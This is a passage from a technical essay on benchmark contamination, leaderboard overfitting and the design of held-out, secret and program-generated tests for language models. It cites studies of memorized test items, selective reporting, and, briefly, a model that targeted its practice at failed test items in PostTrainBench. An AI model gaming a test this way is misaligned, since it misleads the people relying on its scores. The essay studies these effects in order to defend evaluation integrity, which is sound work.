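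Talwar's example of harmless contamination is a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many riders will ask "How much is a monthly pass?", and a memorized answer serves them as well as any other. If an evaluator removed the question because it appears widely online, the score would be a worse measure of how well the chatbot serves riders. A memorized answer becomes wrong when the fare changes, but the theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed set of questions and answers.

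The evaluator can check whether a few questions dominate by drawing a second sample and counting how much of it the first one covers. Suppose the first sample covers 92% of the second, and the model gets 95% of that part right. Apart from sampling error, its accuracy is between 87.4%, if it gets everything else wrong, and 95.4%, if it gets everything else right. When the questions are more varied, the bounds are still valid but too wide to be useful.

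Exposure also increases sampling error. The number of samples needed for an error of α grows as 1/α² for a fresh test, but roughly as k/α² for an exposed one, where k is the number of common questions. The exposed test needs more because the model's mistakes could fall on questions that happen to be rarer in the sample than in real use. With 100 common questions, the evaluator may need about 100 times as many samples as with a fresh test.

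Some real uses fit this description better than others. In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the 1,000 most common make up nearly three quarters of the text and the top 100,000 nearly 99%. An evaluator could therefore use a moderate number of words to test a program that reads English aloud. Talwar also cites a finding that more than 30% of prompts to ChatGPT fall into 66 tasks. This is weaker evidence, because a model that has memorized the answer to one prompt may fail another prompt for the same task. Competition mathematics is at the other extreme, because the people who write the problems try never to use one twice.

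### Two models that look the same

Evaluation fails for more varied questions because a sample can't distinguish models that differ only outside it. Suppose two models give the same correct answers to every sampled question, but on all other questions one is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees no difference, so both models must get the same estimate. If the sampled questions make up 40% of use, the models' true accuracies are 100% and 40%, and any estimate is at least 30 points off for one of them. In general, if a share m of use lies outside the sample, the worst-case error is at least m/2.

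For a benchmark of 500 competition problems, m is close to 1, so the score alone proves almost nothing about a model that may have memorized the problems.

Talwar acknowledges that the proof assumes a very adversarial learner. Nobody builds a model to fail on everything outside a test, and a real model that does well on an exposed test usually has some ability on new questions too. But an evaluator needs evidence beyond the test outputs to believe this, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Talwar leaves open which assumptions about the learner an evaluator could check.

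### Asking the model further questions

An evaluator can sometimes do better by asking the model new questions, even without knowing their answers. This works when a rule connects the correct answer to one question with the correct answers to others. Talwar's method relies on self-correctors, which computer scientists developed for testing programs. A self-corrector works out an answer from the model's responses to other, randomly chosen questions.

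Parity functions are the standard example. A parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Write x ⊕ r for the string that has a 1 wherever x and r differ. Every parity function c then satisfies:

c(x) = c(x ⊕ r) ⊕ c(r)

Suppose the hidden positions are the first and third, and x is 1011. Both positions contain a 1, so the correct answer is 0. The evaluator can recover it without asking about x:

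1. Pick a random string r, such as 0110, and compute x ⊕ r = 1101.
2. Ask the model about 0110 and 1101. A correct model answers 1 to both.
3. Combine the answers: 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

Suppose the strings are 100 bits long and a model has memorized the correct answers to 1,000 sample strings but follows the wrong parity rule everywhere else. It scores 100% on the sample. Self-correction uses random strings that are almost certainly not in the sample, so the corrected answers come from the wrong rule. They match the known answers only about half the time, because two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings. Checking that the model follows some parity rule would not catch this, since it follows one almost perfectly.

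If the model follows the right rule but gets 5% of strings wrong, each self-corrected answer is wrong at most 10% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r removes nearly all of those errors. The evaluator can then estimate the model's 5% error rate by comparing its direct answers with the corrected ones on fresh strings.

The method still needs enough questions with known answers to identify the rule, which for parity means roughly one per bit in a string. Talwar extends it to other simple functions, such as those that depend on only a few bits. Arithmetic has similar rules, so an evaluator could check a memorized 12 × 8 by asking for 5 × 8 and 7 × 8 and adding the answers. Questions about law or history have no comparable rule. The nearest common practice is to shuffle multiple-choice options, which Talwar describes as somewhat reminiscent of self-correction.

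### Picking the best of 1,000 curricula

A test can also become less reliable when no model has trained on it. Suppose a program searches for a good self-generated curriculum by varying the proposer's instructions, the reward and the mix of tasks. It trains a model with each setting and keeps the one with the best test score. This search uses the test only after each training run, unlike methods that reward a proposer through reference problems. The chosen model's score is still too high, because picking the highest score favours models that were lucky on these particular items.

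With 500 items and a true accuracy of 60%, the random error of one score is about 2.2 points. If every candidate has that accuracy and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be:

| Candidates | Best score | Gain from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.4% | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 65.5% | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 67.1% | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 68.4% | 8.4 points |

On a new test, the winner would be expected to score 60% again. Using 2,000 items instead of 500 would halve the gains.

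Real candidates are not independent. If they tend to fail on the same items, luck moves their scores up and down together, and the best one stands out less. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For models of equal accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the 7.1-point gain to about 4.5 points. Models trained from the same base model on similar curricula may be even more alike.

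*LLM Olympiad* (2026) cites evidence that companies tried up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and disclosed only the best. If 27 independent versions all had a true accuracy of 60% on a 500-item test, the best one would score about 4 points above that by chance.

A reused test can overstate performance much more when a search uses earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of those sets on each question. On average, the kept sets are right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions and 500 questions, the vote would score about 79% on this test but still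 only about 50% on new questions. The best single submission would score about 57% on this test.

With n items, the error grows at most in proportion to √(log k / n) for k candidates fixed in advance, but it can grow as √(k/n) if the candidates depend on earlier scores. A program that searches for curricula doesn't set answers one by one, but its candidates do depend on earlier scores if it builds each new curriculum from the previous winners, whose high scores were partly luck.

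### Revealing less with each score

The remedies limit how much a developer can learn about the test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why this works. If all earlier feedback fits in b bits, there are at most 2^b possible feedback histories, so the bound on the chance of a misleading result is 2^b times the bound for a model chosen in advance. On a 500-item test, a model chosen in advance has at most a 0.0045% chance of scoring 10 percentage points too high. After 8 yes-or-no answers about the test, the bound for the next model is 1.2%. After 15, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

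Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points, it would work like this:

| Candidate's actual score | Score the developer sees |
|---|---|
| 60.0% | 60% |
| 61.3% | 60% |
| 62.9% | 62% |
| 63.5% | 62% |

The developer never learns that the fourth candidate did better than the third, so later candidates can't build on a difference that may be luck. The published score can improve only a limited number of times between 0% and 100%, so the developer gets little feedback in total. Blum and Hardt prove that, whatever strategy the developer uses, the published best score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best candidate so far.

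This grows very slowly with the number of candidates, but it is a weak guarantee for a small test. For 1,000 candidates, and leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives about 30 points with 500 items and about 7 with 50,000. The mechanism did much better than its guarantee in experiments, which used a version that sets its own margin by publishing a score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two candidates. The bias stayed small under a voting attack adapted to the mechanism, on 4,000 labels. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the mechanism produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, though there had been little overfitting to prevent.

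The guarantee also assumes one sequence of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant has M accounts, the number of test items needed for an error of ε grows roughly as M/ε³. A search with 20 separate branches, each with its own Ladder, would be like a participant with 20 accounts. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) still lists the Ladder among the remedies for this kind of overfitting.

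Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, needs two sets of items from the same source. The developer can use the first set freely, and a program guards the second. For each candidate, the program compares the two scores:

- If they are close, it says only that the first score holds up.
- If they are far apart, it returns the score on the guarded set with random noise added.

A candidate that scored 70% on the open set and 69% on the guarded set would have its open-set score confirmed. One that scored 78% and 66% would get a figure near 66%. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the number of guarded items, n, as long as the two scores disagree no more than about n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit on disagreements as a weakness. Because these are growth rates, a developer with 500 guarded items can't use them to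 calculate exactly how many candidates can be tested safely.

The method would fail if a developer used self-written training tasks as the open set. Those tasks differ from the test in difficulty and style, so the two scores would disagree for almost every candidate, and the disagreements would soon use up the allowance. The developer would instead have to set aside part of the benchmark as the open set. Neither mechanism helps if test items have leaked into training, because both work only if the guarded items influence the models solely through the published feedback.

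### Do rankings survive?

Many evaluators only want to know which of two models is better, and a ranking can be right even if every score is too high. The best evidence for this is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected new images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and retested a wide range of models.

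Accuracy on the new test images was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. Sampling error was too small to explain the drop, which left two possible causes, tuning on the old test and harder new images. If tuning were the cause, later models should have dropped more, since their developers had seen more earlier results, but they dropped slightly less. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest new images, so they attribute the drop mainly to harder images.

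Similarity between models helps explain why reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason: researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt concludes that benchmarks mainly rank models, because absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets.

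This is less helpful for choosing among 1,000 similar curricula. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so most of the gaps were much larger than the random error. Near the top, where the gaps were small, the model in fourth place moved to first on the new images and the previous leader fell to third. If all the candidates have a true accuracy of about 60%, their order on a 500-item test is mostly due to chance.

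Unequal practice is a more serious problem. Image models of that period mostly learned from the same training set, whereas models that write their own curricula practise different things. Suppose curriculum A produces a model that solves 62% of new problems, and curriculum B produces one that solves 66%. If A includes many close variants of the test items, its model might score 72% on the test and rank above B's. Repeating the test would give the same wrong order, because the error isn't due to chance.

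Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They further trained copies of models from before November 2023 on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems. The copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found a similar effect for Chatbot Arena, where training on data from the site raised scores on Arena-style tests but had little or no effect on MMLU.

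Hardt accepts that a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured how far 24 benchmarks agreed on the order of 61 language models. It used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on about 24% of pairs on average. Even the two mathematics benchmarks reached only 0.55. When every model first had the same practice for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, and disagreement fell to about 12% of pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) also found that equal practice nearly removed the average 27-point lead of specially trained mathematics models over their base model.

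Scores after equal practice reflect that extra training, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using the more consistent ranking to choose a model to adapt, and testing a model directly if someone will use it without adapting it.

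## Tests written after training and kept apart from it

Equal practice gives a fairer ranking, but to measure how a model does on problems it hasn't practised, evaluators need items that had no influence on its training. They can keep a test separate from training in three ways, and one test can combine them.

| Separation | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time: someone writes the items after the developer has fixed the model | Any influence of these items on the model | The model may have met equivalent problems, and later models may train on the items |
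| Secrecy: nobody outside the evaluation sees the items | Copying, even by later models | Items can leak during testing, and the model may have met equivalent problems |
| Origin: the items come from people and sources that share nothing with the training-task generator | A common source that puts the same problem in both | Two sources can arrive at the same problem independently, and later models may train on published items |

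### New items and old problems

GSM1k, from 2024, is an early example of a test separated from training by time. People wrote about a thousand new grade-school word problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems (Bommarito, 2026, *SHELF*). On tests of this size, chance alone would rarely move one model's score by more than about four points. Many of the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop, so the new problems can't have been much harder in general.

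A newly written item can still pose a problem that the model has practised. Suppose a problem of the form a × b − c, such as the baker problem, has 20,000 sensible choices of numbers. If 5% of the 81,920 questions in a SPICE run had this form, with numbers drawn evenly from those choices, a new item's numbers would have about an 18% chance of having already appeared in training. After a million questions of this form, a match would be almost certain.

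An item written after training can't have been copied into it, but it may still happen to resemble a task the model practised. Such coincidences don't bias the score, though they weaken the claim that the model can solve problems unlike the ones it practised.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, had none of the three separations. Each task came from a bug fix in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The problems and their solutions were public, older than current models, and part of the code that many developers train their models on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company no longer reports scores on it.

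The first is that models had memorized some of the tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of each task, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how often this happened, so we don't know how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorized.

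The second is faulty grading. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that the description left out.

A model that has memorized the original fix can also meet these unstated requirements, so the faulty tests favor models that saw the fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only". The model's reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced it.

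OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, and frontier systems now solve almost all of the new version's tasks. The public fixes are still older than the models, so the models may be recalling some of them from training.

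### DeepSWE before and after publication

The company Datacurve wrote its own tasks for DeepSWE rather than taking them from public fixes. The tasks cover 91 active open-source projects, and Epoch AI notes that agents work on the tasks without internet access. A model that finished training before DeepSWE's release could not have seen the solutions.

That guarantee doesn't cover later models. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* package includes the hidden tests and a reference solution for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page draws on 36,289 released results for individual tasks, which show where particular models fail. A developer could use either to write training tasks.

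By early October 2026, four leading models had scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. With 113 tasks, the random error on each score is about 4 points, so the benchmark could no longer rank these models. Later that month, Meta reported 79.0% for one of its models, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

Vrdoljak and colleagues tested the same four models on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a set of 100 new tasks, where the models scored from 32.5% to 67.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third of seven models on DeepSWE but sixth on the new tasks. Practice on tasks like DeepSWE's could explain both this drop and the model's lower score on altered DeepSWE tasks. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways, since ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, lets each model use the tools its provider designed for it, and includes only tasks that were hard for current frontier models. Vrdoljak and colleagues call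 the comparison indicative rather than controlled.

Choosing tasks because current models fail them also makes the scores a poor guide to performance on ordinary programming work. The models used to choose the tasks may score lower than equally good models that weren't used.

### What secrecy adds

Vrdoljak and colleagues released only 24 of their 100 tasks so that the test would stay useful for later models. They also compared all 100 with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets, and a language model reviewed the closest pairs. None of the tasks duplicated a public one. However, the projects are public, so a model's training data may include the surrounding code even if it doesn't include the requested change.

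The split can also help detect leaks. If later models improve much more on the 24 public tasks than on the 76 private ones, they have probably trained on the public tasks or close variants. With so few tasks, only a large effect would be detectable. For the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, the difference between the two scores would have a random error of about 5.6 points, so even a 10-point gap could be due to chance.

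A test built from private code is secret and also comes from a different source than the training tasks. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents work on problems such as billing and taxes in codebases licensed from businesses. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so results may not carry over to other companies' code.

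### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether private benchmarks resist saturation, which they define as the loss of reliable differences between the best models. They compared the highest score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²)

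A value near 1 means the best five models are indistinguishable. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7. The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy cut the share of saturated benchmarks from 50% to 25%, four private benchmarks would still include two or more saturated ones about 26% of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The study also compared benchmarks at one point in time and did not measure how fast each one saturated.

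The index also depends heavily on how it treats sample size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n items. For 500 items and scores of 90% and 88%, this gives a saturation of 0.96, while using all 500 items would give 0.36. The order of the benchmarks changed little between the two methods, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category.

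Even a firm result would not show that keeping a test private fails to prevent contamination. The best models may score alike on a private test because they have all learned the skill, in which case their scores can be accurate without ranking the models. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimization against a fixed target also makes scores converge, but say that their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

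### How secret items leak through testing

An evaluator testing a model that runs on a company's servers has to send it the questions. The company could save them, and an outsider would find it hard to enforce a contract that forbids this. Running ExpertCrowd-SWE's 76 private tasks five times on seven models takes about 2,660 runs, each of which sends the task text to someone else's server. The agents cannot access the reference solutions or grading programs, but a company could still build new training tasks from its model's attempts.

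Results also leak information about the test. An overall score on a 500-item test has 501 possible values, so it carries at most about 9 bits. A list of which items the model passed can carry 500 bits, and a developer can use it to focus practice on the failures, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *PostTrainBench*. An evaluator can reduce both kinds of leak by running the model on the evaluator's own machines and returning only a rounded score.

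### Fresh items from a model

Models can write new items for every evaluation much faster than people can. Three recent systems use models this way, each with different evidence that its items are new.

In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a group of models writes a test, takes it and grades the answers. Given a short description of what to test, such as legal analysis, a "teacher" model lists the ways questions could vary, writes a grading guide, and writes a question for each chosen combination of these variations. Models from several companies grade the answers, and graders that disagree with the rest can receive less weight.

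To check for copying, Apartsin and Aperstein searched 400 generated items for 13-word runs from 491 items in five public datasets. Those 491 items contained 110,784 distinct runs, and none appeared in the generated items. This rules out long copied passages from the 491 items, but not from the rest of the five datasets or from any other benchmark. It is also almost no evidence against paraphrasing. Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that the search doesn't cover any model's full pretraining data.

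New wording can hide familiar content. For example, one published CoEval item is a question about how lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, interacts with oral contraceptives in a pregnant woman who takes both. That interaction is standard textbook material. The question is also strange, since a pregnant woman has no reason to take contraceptives, but CoEval has no human review that would catch this.

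In a separate experiment, Apartsin and Aperstein trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions and compared it with GPT-4o mini:

| Model | 200 memorized questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model, after training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model lost its lead on the new questions. But with 100 questions, the difference between 81% and 74% could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show which model is better. The experiment also used copies of test questions, and a model trained on equivalent questions instead might have kept its advantage on new ones.

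*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) relies on the origin of its test items. Its system, FLAME, writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first works out a solution in several steps, each using a concept from the chapter, and then writes a question that requires those steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checks the result. The researchers removed the books' own exercises so that the system would not reproduce them.

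This procedure can combine known concepts in new ways, so some questions may have a new template. But the models may have trained on the same textbooks. The prompts also include a few sample problems from an existing benchmark, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which could influence the new questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which helped write the questions, are also among the 12 models that the researchers tested.

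Bommarito's SHELF tests how well software sorts texts by subject, genre and other library categories. Models wrote its 62,899 documents in or after November 2025. Every embedding model in the main comparison is older, so none could have been trained on these documents. Bommarito claims only what this timing supports, and warns that new documents can still share patterns typical of the models that wrote them.

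SHELF also shows how easily related items end up on both sides of a split. Each newer document follows a specification that sets its subject, genre, audience and other features, and several models write to the same specification. In a pilot with 600 specifications, a random split put documents from 598 of them in more than one part of the data. Bommarito solved this by keeping all documents with the same specification in the same part.

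### When the test writer resembles the training-task writer

CoEval, FLAME and SHELF could all produce items that no model has seen and still favour a model trained on tasks it wrote itself. If the test writer and the training-task writer are built from similar models, they may tend to produce the same kinds of problems, phrasing and answers.

Suppose users bring equal numbers of two kinds of problem, A and B, but the writer of the training tasks and the writer of the test both choose A 80% of the time. After practising mostly on A, the model solves 90% of A and 50% of B. It therefore scores 82% on the test but solves only 70% of users' problems. The test overstates the model's success rate by 12 points even if it contains no copies or semantic duplicates of the training tasks.

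Shared mistakes can have a similar effect. If 3% of the test's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, while a model that learned the same mistakes in training scores 100%.

The closest measurements concern graders rather than test writers. Apartsin and Aperstein cite two studies which found that models give higher scores to answers from their own family or from related models. In CoEval, they measured how much more GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers than the other graders did. The effect was small and inconsistent, at +0.04, −0.04 and −0.04 in three subjects on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered only one model and 40 questions per subject, so it doesn't rule out a modest bias.

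Another of their experiments shows why a larger group of writers or graders isn't always safer. Adding six graders that gave random scores to four ordinary ones did little harm when the system weighted graders by agreement. But when five graders shared a systematic error, they outnumbered the four good ones, and the ranking came out reversed. A large group of test writers with the same habits could fail in the same way.

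Model-written questions may also be easier for models. Bommarito cites a study in which models wrote new versions of two reading tests. The new questions followed the original guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written ones. The phrasing may have been more familiar to the models, or the questions may have been simpler.

An evaluator could measure shared bias directly by having two model families, A and B, each write both a training set and a test. These are invented results:

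| Training tasks | Test by A | Test by B |
|---|---|---|
| By A | 74% | 66% |
| By B | 69% | 73% |

The average score is 73.5% when the same model family wrote the training and test sets and 67.5% when different families did, so sharing a writer adds 6 points. This comparison accounts for differences in test difficulty and overall training set quality. It can't detect the effect of habits that both families share, so a third test written by people would be useful.

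### A design for a held-out test

Suppose a developer is about to train a model on tasks the model writes itself and wants an outside evaluator to test it on 500 new items. The test can combine all three separations.

Before training starts, the evaluator names ten task families, such as scheduling problems or geometry proofs, and the developer excludes them from the curriculum. The evaluator later picks three at random for the test, so the developer can't prepare for those three specifically. The model loses practice on all ten families, and the developer needs a filter that classifies every proposed task. Pretraining will already have covered most families, so a high score shows that the model can do tasks it didn't practise during self-play, but doesn't show that it can do tasks that were absent from all its training.

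The evaluator then chooses a test writer from a different lineage, meaning one that shares no base model or known training data with the proposer. This may exclude the best available writer. Being from a different company is only a rough sign of a different lineage, because models learn from much of the same web text and sometimes from each other's output. Human writers are more clearly separate from the proposer but take far longer. Cognition reports that developers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, so 100 such tasks would take more than 4,000 hours.

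The evaluator writes the items during training and publishes a cryptographic hash of them before training ends. The hashed file should include a long random number so that nobody can confirm a guess about the items by hashing it. After the test, the evaluator releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This takes almost no effort and prevents the evaluator from choosing items after seeing what the finished model gets wrong. An evaluator could still secretly prepare several tests, publish a hash for each, and reveal only the most convenient one. There should therefore be one public hash for each planned evaluation.

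The hash doesn't prove that the items stayed secret, and items that exist before training ends could have leaked into it. The evaluator could instead hash the instructions and an openly available generator, then take the random seed from a public lottery or similar event after training ends, as they could for a test made by a program. The items wouldn't exist until then. However, nobody could review them in advance, and other people must be able to rerun the generator exactly.

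All the models in the comparison take the test once, at about the same time, and the evaluator then retires it. Every later evaluation needs new items, which are affordable if a model writes them but very expensive if people do. One-time use doesn't stop a developer from requesting repeated tests and announcing only the best result, so the evaluator should publish every result.

Finally, people check a random sample of the items before any model sees them. Experts who checked samples of FLAME's questions took about 24 minutes per question and found errors in 3% of the machine-learning sample and none in the finance samples. At that speed, checking 100 of the 500 items would take 40 hours. If the experts found no errors in those 100, the evaluator could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all the items are faulty.

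A correct item may not be new. If the developer shares its training log under a confidentiality agreement, the experts can also compare each of the 100 sampled items with the five closest training tasks found by a search, which adds 500 pairs to read. If 4 of the 100 items have a semantic duplicate, the rate for the whole test is probably between 1% and 10%. The experts will miss duplicates that the search doesn't retrieve, and they can't check pretraining data that the developer doesn't have.

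## Tests made by a program

In procedural generation, an ordinary computer program writes the test items instead of a person or a language model. The program can produce thousands of items in a second and compute their answers, and none of the items need to be written until a model's training has ended.

### How a generator works

A generator needs a template, parameters that set the size of the problem, a random seed that fixes the program's random choices, and a routine that computes the answer. This one writes versions of the baker problem:

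```
make_item(seed, max_trays, max_rolls):
    start the random numbers from seed
    a = random whole number from 2 to max_trays
    b = random whole number from 2 to max_rolls
    c = random whole number from 1 to a × b − 1
    question = "A baker makes {a} trays of {b} rolls
                and sells {c} rolls. How many are left?"
    answer = a × b − c
    return question, answer
```

If the program draws 12, 8 and 70, it returns the original problem and the answer 26. With both limits set to 20, it can write 43,320 different problems.

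The same seed and settings always give the same item, so other people can reproduce a test. But a developer who trains with the same program, settings and seed will train on exact copies of the test. A generated test published as a fixed file is no safer than any other benchmark. For example, ZebraLogic's puzzles came from a program, and about half of them ended up in Olmo 3's training data.

### How much of a test practice can cover

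Chen and colleagues tested one of their self-questioning models on 4,096 program-made multiplications of two three-digit numbers. There are 900 three-digit numbers, and so 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered products. If a model trains on N products drawn uniformly at random, the expected share of all products that it has practised is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/810,000)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/810,000)

The last column of the table also counts a product as practised if the training data contained it with the two numbers swapped.

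| Training tasks N | Products practised | Practised in either order |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 70.9% | 91.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 97.5% | 99.9% |

After training on a million random three-digit products, a model has already seen most of the problems in a test of such products. After training on only 10,000, recalled answers could add at most about 2 points to its score. Chen and colleagues' model improved from 79.1% to 94.8%, so if its proposer wrote no more than 10,000 random products, most of the gain must have come from something other than recall. Some of it may have come from formatting, since a version rewarded only for its answer format averaged 82.6%.

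Longer problems almost never repeat. An expression with eleven random whole numbers from 0 to 100, joined by ten random operations, has more than 10²⁸ versions even without brackets. After a million training tasks, the chance that a new expression has already appeared is about 1 in 10²². But a model that has worked through a million such expressions has practised everything the template requires, including the order of operations and carrying results from one step to the next. A large number of possible problems therefore ensures only that each item is new, and the model may still know the template well.

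### Completing half-hidden questions

New instances are enough to reveal that a model has memorized an old benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to investigate why several studies had found that reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little or nothing for Meta's Llama models.

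The researchers first showed each model the opening 60% of a test question and checked whether it wrote the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed exactly.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
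| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when it saw only the first 60% of each question, and 72.2% when it saw the whole question. On LiveMathBench, it correctly answered 2% of the partial questions.

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5's release, so memorization would explain the fall to zero. The small size of the newer tests can't explain it, because a result of 0 out of 100 would be unlikely if the true completion rate on LiveMathBench were above 3%. However, the models had memorized almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a test's age doesn't necessarily mean it has leaked.

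The result for Qwen2.5-7B matters for self-play because the Absolute Zero Reasoner started from a model in the same series and was tested on MATH-500. The later Qwen3 models show the same pattern. The 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of the problems in MATH-500 and none from the two newest tests.

### Random rewards on a clean test

Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with i steps, it joins a stored expression with j steps to another with i − 1 − j steps by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The researchers made 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps, all newer than Qwen2.5.

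Many answers are long decimals, such as 6490.42220471333, which a model almost never gets exactly right. The reward therefore gives partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 6490.42, an answer of 6490.92 scores about 0.75 and 6500 scores about 0.50.

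The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the 5-step problems and tested it on the other 300, then did the same with 10-step problems. They compared these results with MATH-500 results after similar training.

| Reward during training | Effect on MATH-500 | Effect on RandomCalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Higher score | Steady improvement, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model |
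| Random, 1 or 0 with equal probability | Clearly higher score | Unstable, with small gains at 5 steps that faded at 10 |
| Wrong, for matching a common incorrect answer | Clearly higher score | Unstable, with small gains at 5 steps that faded at 10 |

When they rewarded every incorrect answer on RandomCalculation, the model's performance collapsed.

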